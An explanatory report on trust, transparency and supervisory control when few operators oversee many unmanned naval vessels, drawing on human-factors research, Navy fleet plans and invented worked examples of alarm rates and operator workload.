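# Trust, transparency and oversight in human-robot teams with fewer people

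## Basic concepts: trust, transparency and oversight of robots

In a human-robot team, people and robotic vehicles share a job. People set the aims and are responsible for the outcome, while the vehicles do some or all of the steering, sensing and deciding. Armed forces and commercial operators run such teams at sea, on land and in the air, and many of them want more vehicles with fewer people per vehicle. Galdorisi's *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships* gives an earlier U.S. Navy goal of 350 crewed and 150 uncrewed ships. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up the problems of such teams long before robot boats existed, mostly in aircraft cockpits and process plants. Its terms are still used.

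An invented case shows what the terms mean. A watch officer ashore supervises six unmanned patrol boats at night. "Unmanned" means that nobody is aboard, though many people may still launch, refuel and repair the boats. Each boat steers itself around a patrol area and sorts what its radar and cameras detect into classes such as merchant ship, fishing boat or debris. At 02:40 boat four sends an alert about a small contact two miles away that its software cannot classify, and proposes to follow it at a distance. The other five boats report nothing unusual. The officer can study the images, approve the proposal, take over the steering, or leave boat four alone and keep watching the other screens.

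### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The officer's trust in boat four is separate from her reliance on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition researchers often cite, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, and the officer relies on the boat when she accepts its output or lets it act without checking. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all stop that intention from becoming action. The officer may doubt boat four's software and still leave it unchecked because boat two has just lost its engine.

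The gap between attitude and behaviour occurs in real workplaces. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The managers' presence made the operators rely on the automation, but presumably did not make them trust it more. Trust is also hard to measure because its definitions differ. Another much-cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Questionnaires based on the two definitions therefore measure slightly different things, while a count of button presses measures behaviour rather than trust under either definition.

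A machine's trustworthiness is how well it does the job in the conditions at hand. Trust is calibrated when it matches that performance. Overtrust is trust above what the performance warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) is trust below it. Calibration is difficult partly because trust can be right on average but wrong in each condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boats' software correctly classifies 95 of every 100 contacts in clear weather and 70 of every 100 in heavy rain, and that a fifth of all contacts appear in heavy rain. An officer who always expects 90 correct answers in 100 is right on average (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90), but she trusts the software slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in heavy rain. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows changes in what the machine can do, and "functional specificity"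 for how well it distinguishes between the machine's functions or modes. An officer who has watched a boat avoid collisions for months may also trust its classifier, even though she has only seen evidence that it steers well.

Overtrust and undertrust both do harm. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of undertrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of installing them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the matching behaviours misuse (relying too much) and disuse (relying too little). *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, starts from the same two errors.

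On the patrol, misuse would be accepting a boat's classification of an unlit skiff as debris without looking at the image. The habit behind this is automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable machine too little. Disuse would be re-examining every contact from all six boats, which would use the boats only as cameras and leave the officer no time for boat four. Trust in one machine can also affect trust in others. In the pull-down effect, the officer would start to doubt the other five boats because boat four proved unreliable.

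### Transparency

Transparency is the extent to which a machine shows its operator what it is doing, why, what it expects to happen and how sure it is. An alert that shows only "unclassified contact" provides little transparency. A more useful alert would show the officer that only the radar has detected the contact, that spray is blocking the camera, that the software has classified the contact as a fishing boat with low confidence, and that the robot boat will lose track if the contact speeds up.

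Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposes that a robot should convey its purpose, its current task and progress, how it reaches its conclusions, and the state of its surroundings. His example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The operator will think it is faulty if she believes it is returning to base, but will leave it alone if she knows it is checking a victim for signs of life. She also needs to know how the robot analyses data. If she knows that it finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors, she can discount the result when she learns that somebody has tampered with the sensors. Lyons also wants the display to include information about the human side of the team, such as which tasks belong to the person and which to the robot, and whether the person is overloaded.

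Too much information can overwhelm the officer, though, as it would if six boats each explained everything. Bainbridge had already warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses operators. She also argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even where another method would perform better. Displaying a boat's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate, because high confidence in a wrong decision would mislead the operator.

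### Supervisory control, oversight and degrees of autonomy

An officer exercises supervisory control when she sets patrol areas, speed limits and rules for approaching strangers, lets the boats carry out the work, and intervenes when she needs to. If she advises a boat to pass north of a sandbank and the boat keeps control of its own steering, she is giving remote assistance.

An operator is in the loop when a robot boat waits for her approval before following a contact, and on the loop when the boat will follow unless she stops it. American weapons policy makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a person in the loop selects the targets that the weapon then engages, and a person on the loop can monitor an engagement and halt it. The Pentagon classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology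 is. A "fire and forget" missile, for example, counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked its target.

People often misunderstand the terms used to describe human oversight of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, notes that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a later Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that this does not mean a human in the loop. The revised policy also counts weapons with an operator on the loop as autonomous, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows, so "autonomous" does not necessarily mean "unsupervised". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous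 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the words mean.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and one vehicle can have different degrees for different tasks. Lyons borrows a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who divided work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation can take a small or a large share of each. Boat four collects radar data without help, gets stuck on the analysis, recommends an action and waits for approval, then steers itself if the officer approves. Bainbridge observed the same mixture in process plants, where normal running and shutdown might be automatic while people handled start-up by hand. The officer can therefore learn almost nothing from the label "autonomous boat" about which parts of the work she will have to do.

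Oversight is a person's ability and duty to monitor a machine, step in and answer for the result. A person may still have the duty after losing the ability. An officer who divides her attention equally among six boats gives each ten minutes an hour, so a one-minute manoeuvre will usually begin and end while she is looking elsewhere. Under the procedures, she is still on the loop and answers for the manoeuvre. Sometimes the duty itself is unclear. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the U.S. Congress, of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but Pentagon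 guidance had encouraged such monitoring since 2021.

### What "reduced personnel" can mean

The phrase covers three different changes, and a programme that makes one of them may leave the others alone.

A navy can keep a smaller crew aboard a ship by automating tasks such as engine checks or navigation. The remaining crew can still independently check what the automation displays by looking out of a window, smelling smoke or walking to a failing pump. But they are short of time and people, so when they are tired, their trust in the automation determines which checks they skip.

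Taking everybody off the vessel removes those independent tests. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that Seahawk, a midsize unmanned vessel, sailed with the USS *Theodore Roosevelt* group in October 2026. When its builder Leidos delivered it in 2021, an executive said its mechanical and electrical systems were configured to run for months without maintenance or a crew. That is a manufacturer's claim about the design. Anyone supervising such a vessel has to trust its pumps and generators as well as its navigation. The supervisor learns everything about the vessel's condition, including whether a sensor has failed, through sensors and a radio link. Some of the people taken off the vessel may still be needed on a ship nearby. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* notes that when unmanned systems deploy from Navy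 ships, every operator and technician still needs a bunk and meals on the ship.

The remaining change is fewer supervisors per vehicle. The operator-to-vehicle ratio measures this as the number of people supervising divided by the number of vehicles they supervise at one time, with support staff counted separately. On the night watch it is one to six. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees the marine industry beginning to move from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several. MarineLink describes a demonstration, organised by the U.S. Joint Staff, in which one operator, in or on the loop, directed three unmanned boats to swarm a target. The article doesn't report how many technicians supported the demonstration or how well the operator kept track, so it establishes little more than that one person can give the orders. The number of robots one person can supervise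 at an acceptable level of performance, called the fan-out, depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention.

When there are few people per robot, the officer's trust in each boat affects how she divides her attention. She has to trust that each boat works and that it will alert her if it has trouble. Boat four is the easy case, because its software detected its own uncertainty and raised an alert. If a boat confidently classifies the same contact as debris, it sends no alert, and the officer can't distinguish it from the boats with nothing to report. With one officer for six boats, direct observation is impractical for most of the fleet, most of the time. Lee and See remark that trust takes the place of supervision in such conditions.

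### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge made the best-known argument about what happens to the operators who remain after automation. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

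Taking over requires skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves, and both fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again at the controls. Yet something is usually wrong when operators have to take over, so they need more skill and a lighter load than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of it, but the officer who turns to boat four at 02:40 has no time for that.

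Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer has the job because it decides better and faster than a person, the person also has no good basis for judging in real time whether its decisions are right, a task Bainbridge called impossible. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which seldom needs human intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

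She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides it until nobody can recover. The machine should stop itself where stopping is simple and cheap. Stopping automatically suits a patrol boat in open water better than an aircraft in flight, but it suits the same boat badly in a shipping lane.

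Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and considered an operator who minds one plant. Parts of the argument change when one officer oversees a fleet. If each boat needs help once every thirty hours, six boats need it about once every five, so the officer gets six times the practice and is less likely to be bored. Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms keep operators experienced. But the officer must also keep track of six boats at once, and any improvement in the boats reduces her practice again. Barry Strauch's 2017 review of the paper's legacy, *Ironies of Automation*, is subtitled "Still Unresolved After All These Years". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the human factors discipline itself, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its own remedies would work without that variation. When crew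 planners consider cutting a position to save money, the person in it may also be the one who handles problems the designers did not foresee.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles how many people a robotic fleet needs. Official plans show what a navy intends to buy and how it hopes to crew it, but they are weak evidence that the crewing will work. Formal models derive results from assumptions about attention and reliability, so they are only as good as those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by changing only what a display shows. However, many of them give novices only a short session with an unfamiliar robot, and Lyons advises caution with such studies because a deep understanding of the machine could change how people rely on it.

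Simulator studies and field exercises come closer to the real job, but they usually involve few participants and have staff on hand who would not be there in service. Staffing records from working fleets show how many people operators actually employ, as long as they include staff who do not sit at a console. Robotaxis and delivery drones are ahead of the military in this area. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail how a crew and its automation failed together, but they provide little evidence of how often the same arrangement works, because nobody investigates uneventful watches. Rules establish who is accountable for a vehicle, but other evidence is needed to determine whether that person could have stopped it.

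## Official plans for larger unmanned fleets

In May 2026 the US Navy published a shipbuilding plan with a target of 450 vessels by fiscal year 2031. The target consists of 299 crewed warships, 68 auxiliary ships and 83 unmanned vessels, according to Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). Army Recognition puts the projected total for fiscal 2027 at 395. Military Times reports that the Navy wants to buy 63 unmanned vessels and 122 crewed ships over five years, though its request for the first year covers only five unmanned vessels and 34 crewed ones. The 63 unmanned vessels are 47 medium surface vessels and 16 extra-large underwater vehicles, according to gCaptain. The Cipher Brief cites a 2023 Navy definition of "medium" as less than 200 feet long and under 500 tons, roughly the size of a patrol craft.

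### What the plans count

The Congressional Research Service report *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* records that the Navy's April 2022 plan already contained ranges for the number of large unmanned vehicles, taken from three studies. Military Times's description of the 2026 plan as the first in which the Navy included unmanned vessels in its future fleet projections therefore needs qualifying. The 2026 plan replaces the ranges with one number, a date and a purchasing schedule. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Defense One that before the 2027 budget the Navy had not said how many medium vessels it wanted.

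| Navy document | Crewed ships | Unmanned vessels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range shipbuilding document, June 2021 | 321–372 | 77–140 (large) | *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* |
| Shipbuilding plan, April 2022 | 321–404 | 45–204 (large) | *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* |
| *Force Design 2045* | 350 | 150 (large) | Galdorisi |
| Shipbuilding plan, May 2026, for fiscal 2031 | 299 | 83 | Defense One |

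Unmanned vessels make up 30% of the fleet in *Force Design 2045* (150 of 500) and about 22% in the 2026 plan (83 of 382, excluding auxiliaries). The lower share does not necessarily mean the Navy has cut its ambition, because the 2026 plan's figure is for a much earlier year and includes medium vessels. The plan has 72 medium vessels in service by 2056, but its footnotes mark everything beyond the five-year budget period as under review.

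None of these totals includes small boats, which may matter most for staffing. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's surface development group, expects up to 30 medium vessels and thousands of smaller ones in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*. If 600 small boats were at sea at once (an invented figure), the Navy would need 600 operators on watch at one per boat, or 100 at one per six boats.

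The Navy has started buying medium uncrewed vessels. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* on 29 September 2026 that the Navy planned to order ten vessels from each of three companies. Seven companies were still testing their designs at sea at the time. Richards (2026), in *Prototype Warfare*, lists the main requirements as a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of roughly eight feet, with up to 25 metric tons of payload. The list doesn't limit the number of people needed to operate or repair a vessel, so a design could meet every item on it and still need a large staff ashore.

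Defense One and Military Times give no staffing figures for the unmanned part of the fleet either. The fullest official statement on the subject is *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026), Senate testimony given in April 2026 by the head of the Navy's robotic systems purchasing and its director of surface warfare. They promise unmanned vessels "the proper manning, training, and equipment support", say that scaling up requires personnel, training and infrastructure as well as hulls, and name the squadrons that will introduce the vessels. They do not say how many people will control the vessels, maintain them or keep their communications working. The Navy is also exploring contracts under which companies would operate vessels that they or the government own. Such contracts could reduce the number of sailors per vessel without reducing the total number of people per vessel.

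Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed a "20-40-40" mix. It combines a small share of crewed platforms with larger shares of reusable uncrewed vehicles and consumable weapons, according to *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary published by RUSI, a London defence institute. If the shares refer to numbers of platforms, which is only one possible reading, there would be two reusable vehicles for each crewed platform. But a crewed platform could be a warship or a small armoured vehicle, so the mix does not fix an operator-to-vehicle ratio. It also includes no figure for maintenance or communications staff.

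### The people behind an unmanned vehicle

Removing the crew from a vehicle moves much of their work elsewhere. The Navy has created an enlisted specialty, robotics warfare specialist, for sailors who operate and maintain unmanned systems. Sanders (2025), in *Where Robots Dare*, lists navigation autonomy, computer vision, data systems and machine learning among their subjects. Air University describes a division of these specialists, established in early 2026, who train mostly with small reconnaissance boats. Some vessels may also carry people at times. In Seapower's *Navy Discusses Plans for Limited Optional Manning for Large and Medium USVs*, an earlier programme manager calls the medium vessel "essentially unmanned" but expects it to have some provision for people aboard for limited purposes.

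A vessel that can steer itself sometimes still has a person at the controls. Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, photographed a robotics specialist operating Seahawk through a local remote-control system in April. Seahawk's builder had advertised that it could spend months at sea without maintenance or a crew. Operators may take control for training or close manoeuvres, so the photograph does not contradict that claim, but it shows that the Navy still keeps a person trained to operate the vessel.

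The RUSI commentary says a legacy drone needs up to 150 to 200 people, including several maintenance, piloting and targeting crews, but gives no source for the figure. It describes its author, Richard Drake, only as a guest contributor and does not name his employer, so readers cannot tell from the article whether he has a commercial interest in the control software he recommends. His figure is close to US Air Force estimates, repeated by the Alaska Veterans Museum, of about 168 people for an MQ-1B Predator and 180 for an MQ-9 Reaper, though the estimate for an RQ-4 Global Hawk is 300. The museum is a second-hand source, and its account does not make clear whether the Air Force was counting people per aircraft or per continuous patrol, which can require several aircraft in rotation.

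These totals are not operator-to-vehicle ratios, because most of the 168 people would never be at the controls, and those who fly the aircraft work in shifts. Staffing one seat day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, which is a little over four people at 40 hours each, or about five with leave and training.

Giving each operator more vehicles saves a navy only a limited number of staff, because the vehicles still need support. In an invented example, six patrol boats each need 15 support staff and one operator on watch at all times. Keeping one operator on watch takes five people, so the boats need 30 operators and 90 support staff, or 120 people in total. If one operator supervises all six boats, the navy needs only five operators but still needs the 90 support staff. The number of operators falls by 83%, but the total falls by only 21%. The same thing happens wherever most of the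 staff do maintenance. To cut the total much further, the navy would have to make the boats more reliable, share repair crews between them or accept that more boats will be out of service.

Maintenance is also a weak point in the Navy's budget. Clark told Defense One that in the shipbuilding plan, the cost of sustaining the fleet appears to rise only with inflation while the fleet grows by about a third. He expects future leaders will have to retire or inactivate ships to close the gap. His comment was about the whole fleet, but unmanned vessels would compete for the same maintenance money.

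### The case for one operator and many vehicles

Armed forces have good reasons to want more vehicles per operator. Galdorisi puts personnel at 70% of the lifetime cost of owning a surface ship, and the supply of recruits is limited. Drake notes that most cheap reusable drones in Ukraine have one operator each, and estimates that training an operator for traditional remotely piloted weapons takes three to four weeks. With one operator per drone, a force with 1,000 drones would need 3,000 to 4,000 weeks of training. With one operator for every five drones, it would need 600 to 800 weeks, provided the course stayed the same length.

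The training course might well get longer, because supervising is harder to teach than steering one drone. Drake wants to train operators as supervisors who set objectives, manage risk and step in at critical moments. Bainbridge's warning about training applies here, since a supervisor who seldom intervenes gets little practice on the job.

Frequent updates add to the training load. Drake quotes his RUSI colleagues Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, who wrote in 2024 that drones need changes to software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay ahead of enemy countermeasures. If each change requires retraining, a force with fewer operators has fewer people to retrain. But the updates also make it harder for operators to calibrate their trust. An operator who has watched one version of a classifier for two months knows less about its replacement, which may itself be replaced before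 she has learned its weaknesses.

His remaining arguments are tactical. A small team can control several vehicles from a protected position, which leaves fewer operators near the front and fewer radio emissions for an enemy to detect. Commanders can spread control stations out and move them often. One team can also coordinate a group in which one drone finds a target, another confirms it, a third attacks and a fourth jams the enemy's radios. Separate operators would have to arrange those steps among themselves.

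Drake's scheme is a form of supervisory control. Software navigates, keeps the vehicles out of each other's way and alerts the operator when she needs to intervene, but she still authorises attacks. This reduces her workload only if the alerts come at the right moments. If they come too often, she is back to controlling each vehicle, and a vehicle that does not detect its own error sends no alert. Drake sensibly recommends that buyers measure operator workload and how quickly a group can take on a new task. He offers no trial results for either measure and no estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise, so he makes a case for trying the arrangement but gives little evidence about its limits.

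### Organisation, lost links and lost ships

The Navy has wanted more robotic vessels for years but has struggled to organise itself to buy them. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a secret report from March 2025, attributes this to turnover among senior leaders, shifting priorities and an organisation divided by domain, with separate processes for surface, undersea and air systems. Its auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the squadrons and warfare centres that do most of the testing. They found that robotic systems compete for money with submarines and aircraft carriers and usually get little. They also found that two of the largest programmes, for a large surface vessel and an extra-large underwater vehicle, fixed their requirements early and then could not easily adapt.

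GAO gives no operator numbers, so its findings relate to staffing only indirectly. It warns that focusing on single platforms can hide how much the Navy needs shared technology, such as control systems and communications, which serves vehicles in every domain. GAO does not say so, but a likely result is that an operator who moves from one type of vessel to another must learn a new display and a new set of alerts, which would make it harder for one person to supervise a mixed fleet. Officials also told GAO that nobody had formally defined responsibilities in robotic systems, which caused confusion.

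The audit ended in March 2025. Later that year the Navy put a single executive in charge of buying robotic systems, and Gassler now heads that office. Funding remains a complaint. According to Military Times, Matthew Shortal of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, told a congressional commission in 2026 that he had seen reports of funding being split 96% for crewed systems and 4% for unmanned ones. His unit funded early work on some of the unmanned boats, so he has a stake in the argument.

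The Navy has also not settled who should command the vessels. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said in February 2026 that he faced an "unmanned dilemma" and was not ready to release a strategy. He has suggested a single commander for robotic systems. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, prefers to leave the vessels with the existing surface, submarine and aviation communities, so that more sailors get used to working with them. Martin's arrangement would give more people the direct experience that builds calibrated trust, but a single commander could more easily impose common training. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the Navy to verify that it has a concept of operations before it accepts an unmanned surface vessel.

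Distance causes problems that no reorganisation will fix. In Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down*, Caudle doubts that methods from the war in Ukraine will transfer easily to 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Richards asks how commanders can use a vessel when communications degrade.

When a patrol boat loses its radio link, the officer's display stops updating. She can no longer correct a mistake or call the boat back, and if she was on the loop, she can no longer stop it. The boat can only follow instructions it already has, such as to continue, wait or return to a meeting point. Weapons policy determines whether it may use a weapon in that state. The officer therefore has to decide, before the link fails, how far to trust the boat to handle whatever it might meet until the link returns.

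The loss of the controlling ship is worse, because every boat it controls loses its supervisor at once. Another ship could take over if it had compatible equipment, authority and trained operators. Its watch officer would then have to supervise six boats whose recent behaviour she had not followed, during the battle that sank the first ship. Drake's dispersed control stations would reduce this risk, but each spare station needs equipment and people who can take over at short notice, and a navy has to count those people when it calculates how many staff it saves.

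### The dispute over teaming

The Navy plans to control unmanned ships by keeping crewed ships close to them, an approach called manned-unmanned teaming. Gassler and Trinque tell the Senate that crewed platforms will assure command of robotic systems in the hardest combat conditions. They compare the unmanned vessels to the Scouting Force from before the Second World War, whose cruisers and destroyers searched ahead of the main fleet. Unmanned vessels would scout, screen and harass the enemy, and commanders could send them where they would not risk a crew. The larger ships would then finish the fight.

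Clark thinks teaming crewed and unmanned systems is the wrong design. He told Fabey, in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, that teaming concepts "suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components of the team". His example is a stealthy submarine or F-35 fighter, which stays hidden only if its robotic partner is equally hard to detect. A robot with that much stealth and enough range would be expensive and complex, so the Navy could afford fewer and would be less willing to lose them. Clark wants the Navy to develop more operations that use unmanned systems alone. He says its experiments in the Middle East, Latin America and the Pacific mostly treated robots as remote sensors, decoys or extra missile magazines for crewed units.

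The argument about stealth is strong for submarines and fighters but weaker for a carrier group, which is hard to hide anyway. Clark acknowledged that a medium unmanned vessel could carry additional missiles for such a group. Fabey reports in *Commercial technology driving investments for combat operations, analysis finds* that Clark drew his conclusions from wargames Hudson ran with the Navy over three years. Hudson had not released its analysis when Clark gave the briefing in July 2026, so outsiders could not examine the scenarios or the assumptions about how well the robots and their links would work. Those assumptions matter because a wargame in which unmanned vessels rarely break down or lose contact will favour using them alone.

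Other analysts had taken a more favourable view of teaming in June. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that sending prototypes to sea with crewed ships lets the Navy work out how the two can operate together. Martin expects unmanned vessels to become a routine part of carrier and amphibious groups. Both were arguing that the Navy learns about teaming by practising it. Neither was replying to Clark's wargames or claiming that teaming would win a battle.

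The two concepts make different demands on operators. In a team, a destroyer's crew may depend on a robotic scout for warning of an attack. If they overtrust it, they may leave a gap in their own sensor coverage that puts them in danger. Undertrust leads them to search the same water again with their own radar and helicopters, which removes much of the scout's benefit. They can check the scout's reports against their own sensors, but the people supervising it may also have duties aboard the destroyer, which limits the attention they can give it.

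A group of unmanned vessels operating alone has no such crew nearby. The commander has to use tests and earlier missions to decide before launch what the vessels may do, and may learn of an error only after they have acted. Some overtrust is tolerable because losing a cheap vessel is less serious than losing a crewed ship. It is much less tolerable when the same software error affects the whole group, or when the vessels can harm other people.

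Both kinds of operation took place in 2026. The Navy's Task Force 59 began using 24-foot Corsair boats in the Middle East in late March, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and in June one of them helped rescue the crew of an Army helicopter off Oman. Shortal told the commission that three Corsairs carrying explosives later attacked the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, a use closer to what Clark recommends. Shortal did not say how many people controlled or supported the three boats.

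The main trial of teaming is Seahawk's deployment with the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) dates the departure from San Diego to late September, but The Maritime Executive dates it to 8 October. Preparations included refuelling Seahawk at sea from a crewed tanker, and *Roosevelt* personnel had operated the vessel during the summer's RIMPAC naval exercise near Hawaii. At an earlier RIMPAC, according to CIMSEC, a Navy programme official said that sailors talked about what their unmanned vessels could carry and did not worry about collisions. This is an encouraging sign that they trusted the steering, but it comes from the office responsible for the vessels and does not show whether the sailors trusted the sensors too much or too little.

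The Navy intends to keep pairing unmanned vessels with strike groups. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands its surface forces, wants to try this with every strike group and learn something different each time, Breaking Defense reports. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Navy's second-ranking officer also spoke about the value of medium unmanned vessels in late October. But the Navy did not answer Breaking Defense's questions about what it would test on the *Roosevelt* deployment. Clark pointed out that Seahawk is slower than the carrier and could fall behind. Martin expects the Navy to examine how reliably the group can communicate with Seahawk, and whether the vessel should stay close to the carrier or sail beyond the horizon, where it could detect threats earlier but the crew could no longer see what it was doing.

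## Models of trust and of how many robots one person can supervise

The number of vehicles a navy can give one operator depends on how much of her time each vehicle takes, which depends partly on how much she trusts it. Researchers have mostly modelled trust and the number of vehicles separately. Psychologists have described where trust comes from and how it goes wrong, while roboticists have written formulas for how many robots one person can handle.

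### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. The officer on the night watch may trust boat four because it has classified most of 200 contacts correctly (performance), because she knows that it compares radar with camera images (process), or because its designers built it for coastal patrols like hers (purpose).

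People infer one kind of information from another. They take a good record as a sign of a sound method, and they use what they know of the method to predict how the machine will perform in new conditions. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information and can be fragile when it rests on only one. An officer who knows only boat four's record has little basis for judging how it will perform in weather unlike any in that record.

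People can trust automation before they have any experience with it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of the automation's purpose and had high trust in that purpose from the start. An enthusiastic briefing might produce the same early trust in a crew that has never seen the boat work.

Lee and See also doubt that people decide how much to trust mainly by calculation. People reason about evidence, but they also judge a machine by its category and reputation, and they have feelings about it. Lee and See think these feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences them. In one study they cite, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. They also quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt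 uncomfortable without those signs after the plant switched to computer control. Someone who supervises an unmanned boat from shore lacks the same kind of evidence.

Besides calibration, resolution and functional specificity, Lee and See judge trust by its temporal specificity, which is how closely it follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's ability. If a squall at 03:00 cuts the accuracy of the boats' classifier from 95% to 70%, an officer whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts the classifier less right away. If her trust has low temporal specificity, it falls only after weeks of poor results, long after the squall has passed.

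A navy can't ensure calibrated trust simply by choosing suspicious people. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as an idea for further research, that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

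### False alarms and the base rate

Parasuraman and Riley explain what causes misuse and disuse. How well operators monitor a machine depends on their workload, on how reliable and consistent the machine is, and on how noticeable its status indicators are. False alarms commonly cause disuse. They also describe "abuse" of automation, in which designers automate tasks and managers install the result without considering the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do, as Bainbridge had complained, and this can lead to both misuse and disuse.

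Designers often cause false alarms by ignoring the base rate, which is how common the thing they want to detect is. In an invented example, one contact in 500 is a threat, and an alarm detects 95% of threats but also sounds for 3% of harmless contacts. Among 10,000 contacts there are 20 threats, of which the alarm detects 19. The other 9,980 contacts set off about 299 false alarms, so only 19 of 318 alarms, or 6%, are real. An officer who learns to ignore the alarm will be right 94% of the times it sounds, but she will miss nearly every threat it detects.

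If designers make the alarm less sensitive, it sounds less often but misses more threats. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods (1985) showing that a person with an automated aid may do better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low. False alarms also take up time that a small crew lacks. At one minute each, the 318 alarms take more than five hours.

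### Why transparency is worth less with fewer people

Another invented example shows how reliance affects results. A robot classifies 1,000 contacts and gets 900 right, while the operator, working alone, would get 800 right. The team gets 900 right if she accepts all the robot's answers, and 800 if she distrusts the robot so much that she classifies every contact herself.

Now suppose the robot flags the 150 contacts it is least certain about, and is right on half of them, or 75. It must then be right on 825 of the other 850. If the operator takes over all 150 flagged contacts and gets 80% of them right, together they get 825 + 120 = 945 right, which is more than either could alone.

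If she has time for only 50 flagged contacts, she gets 40 of them right. The robot's answers stand for the other 100, and 50 of those are right, so the total is 825 + 40 + 50 = 915. The robot is just as transparent as before, but the benefit has fallen from 45 extra correct answers to 15 because the operator has time for only a third of the flags. A navy that adds a confidence display to justify a smaller crew may find that the crew doesn't have time to check most of the contacts it flags.

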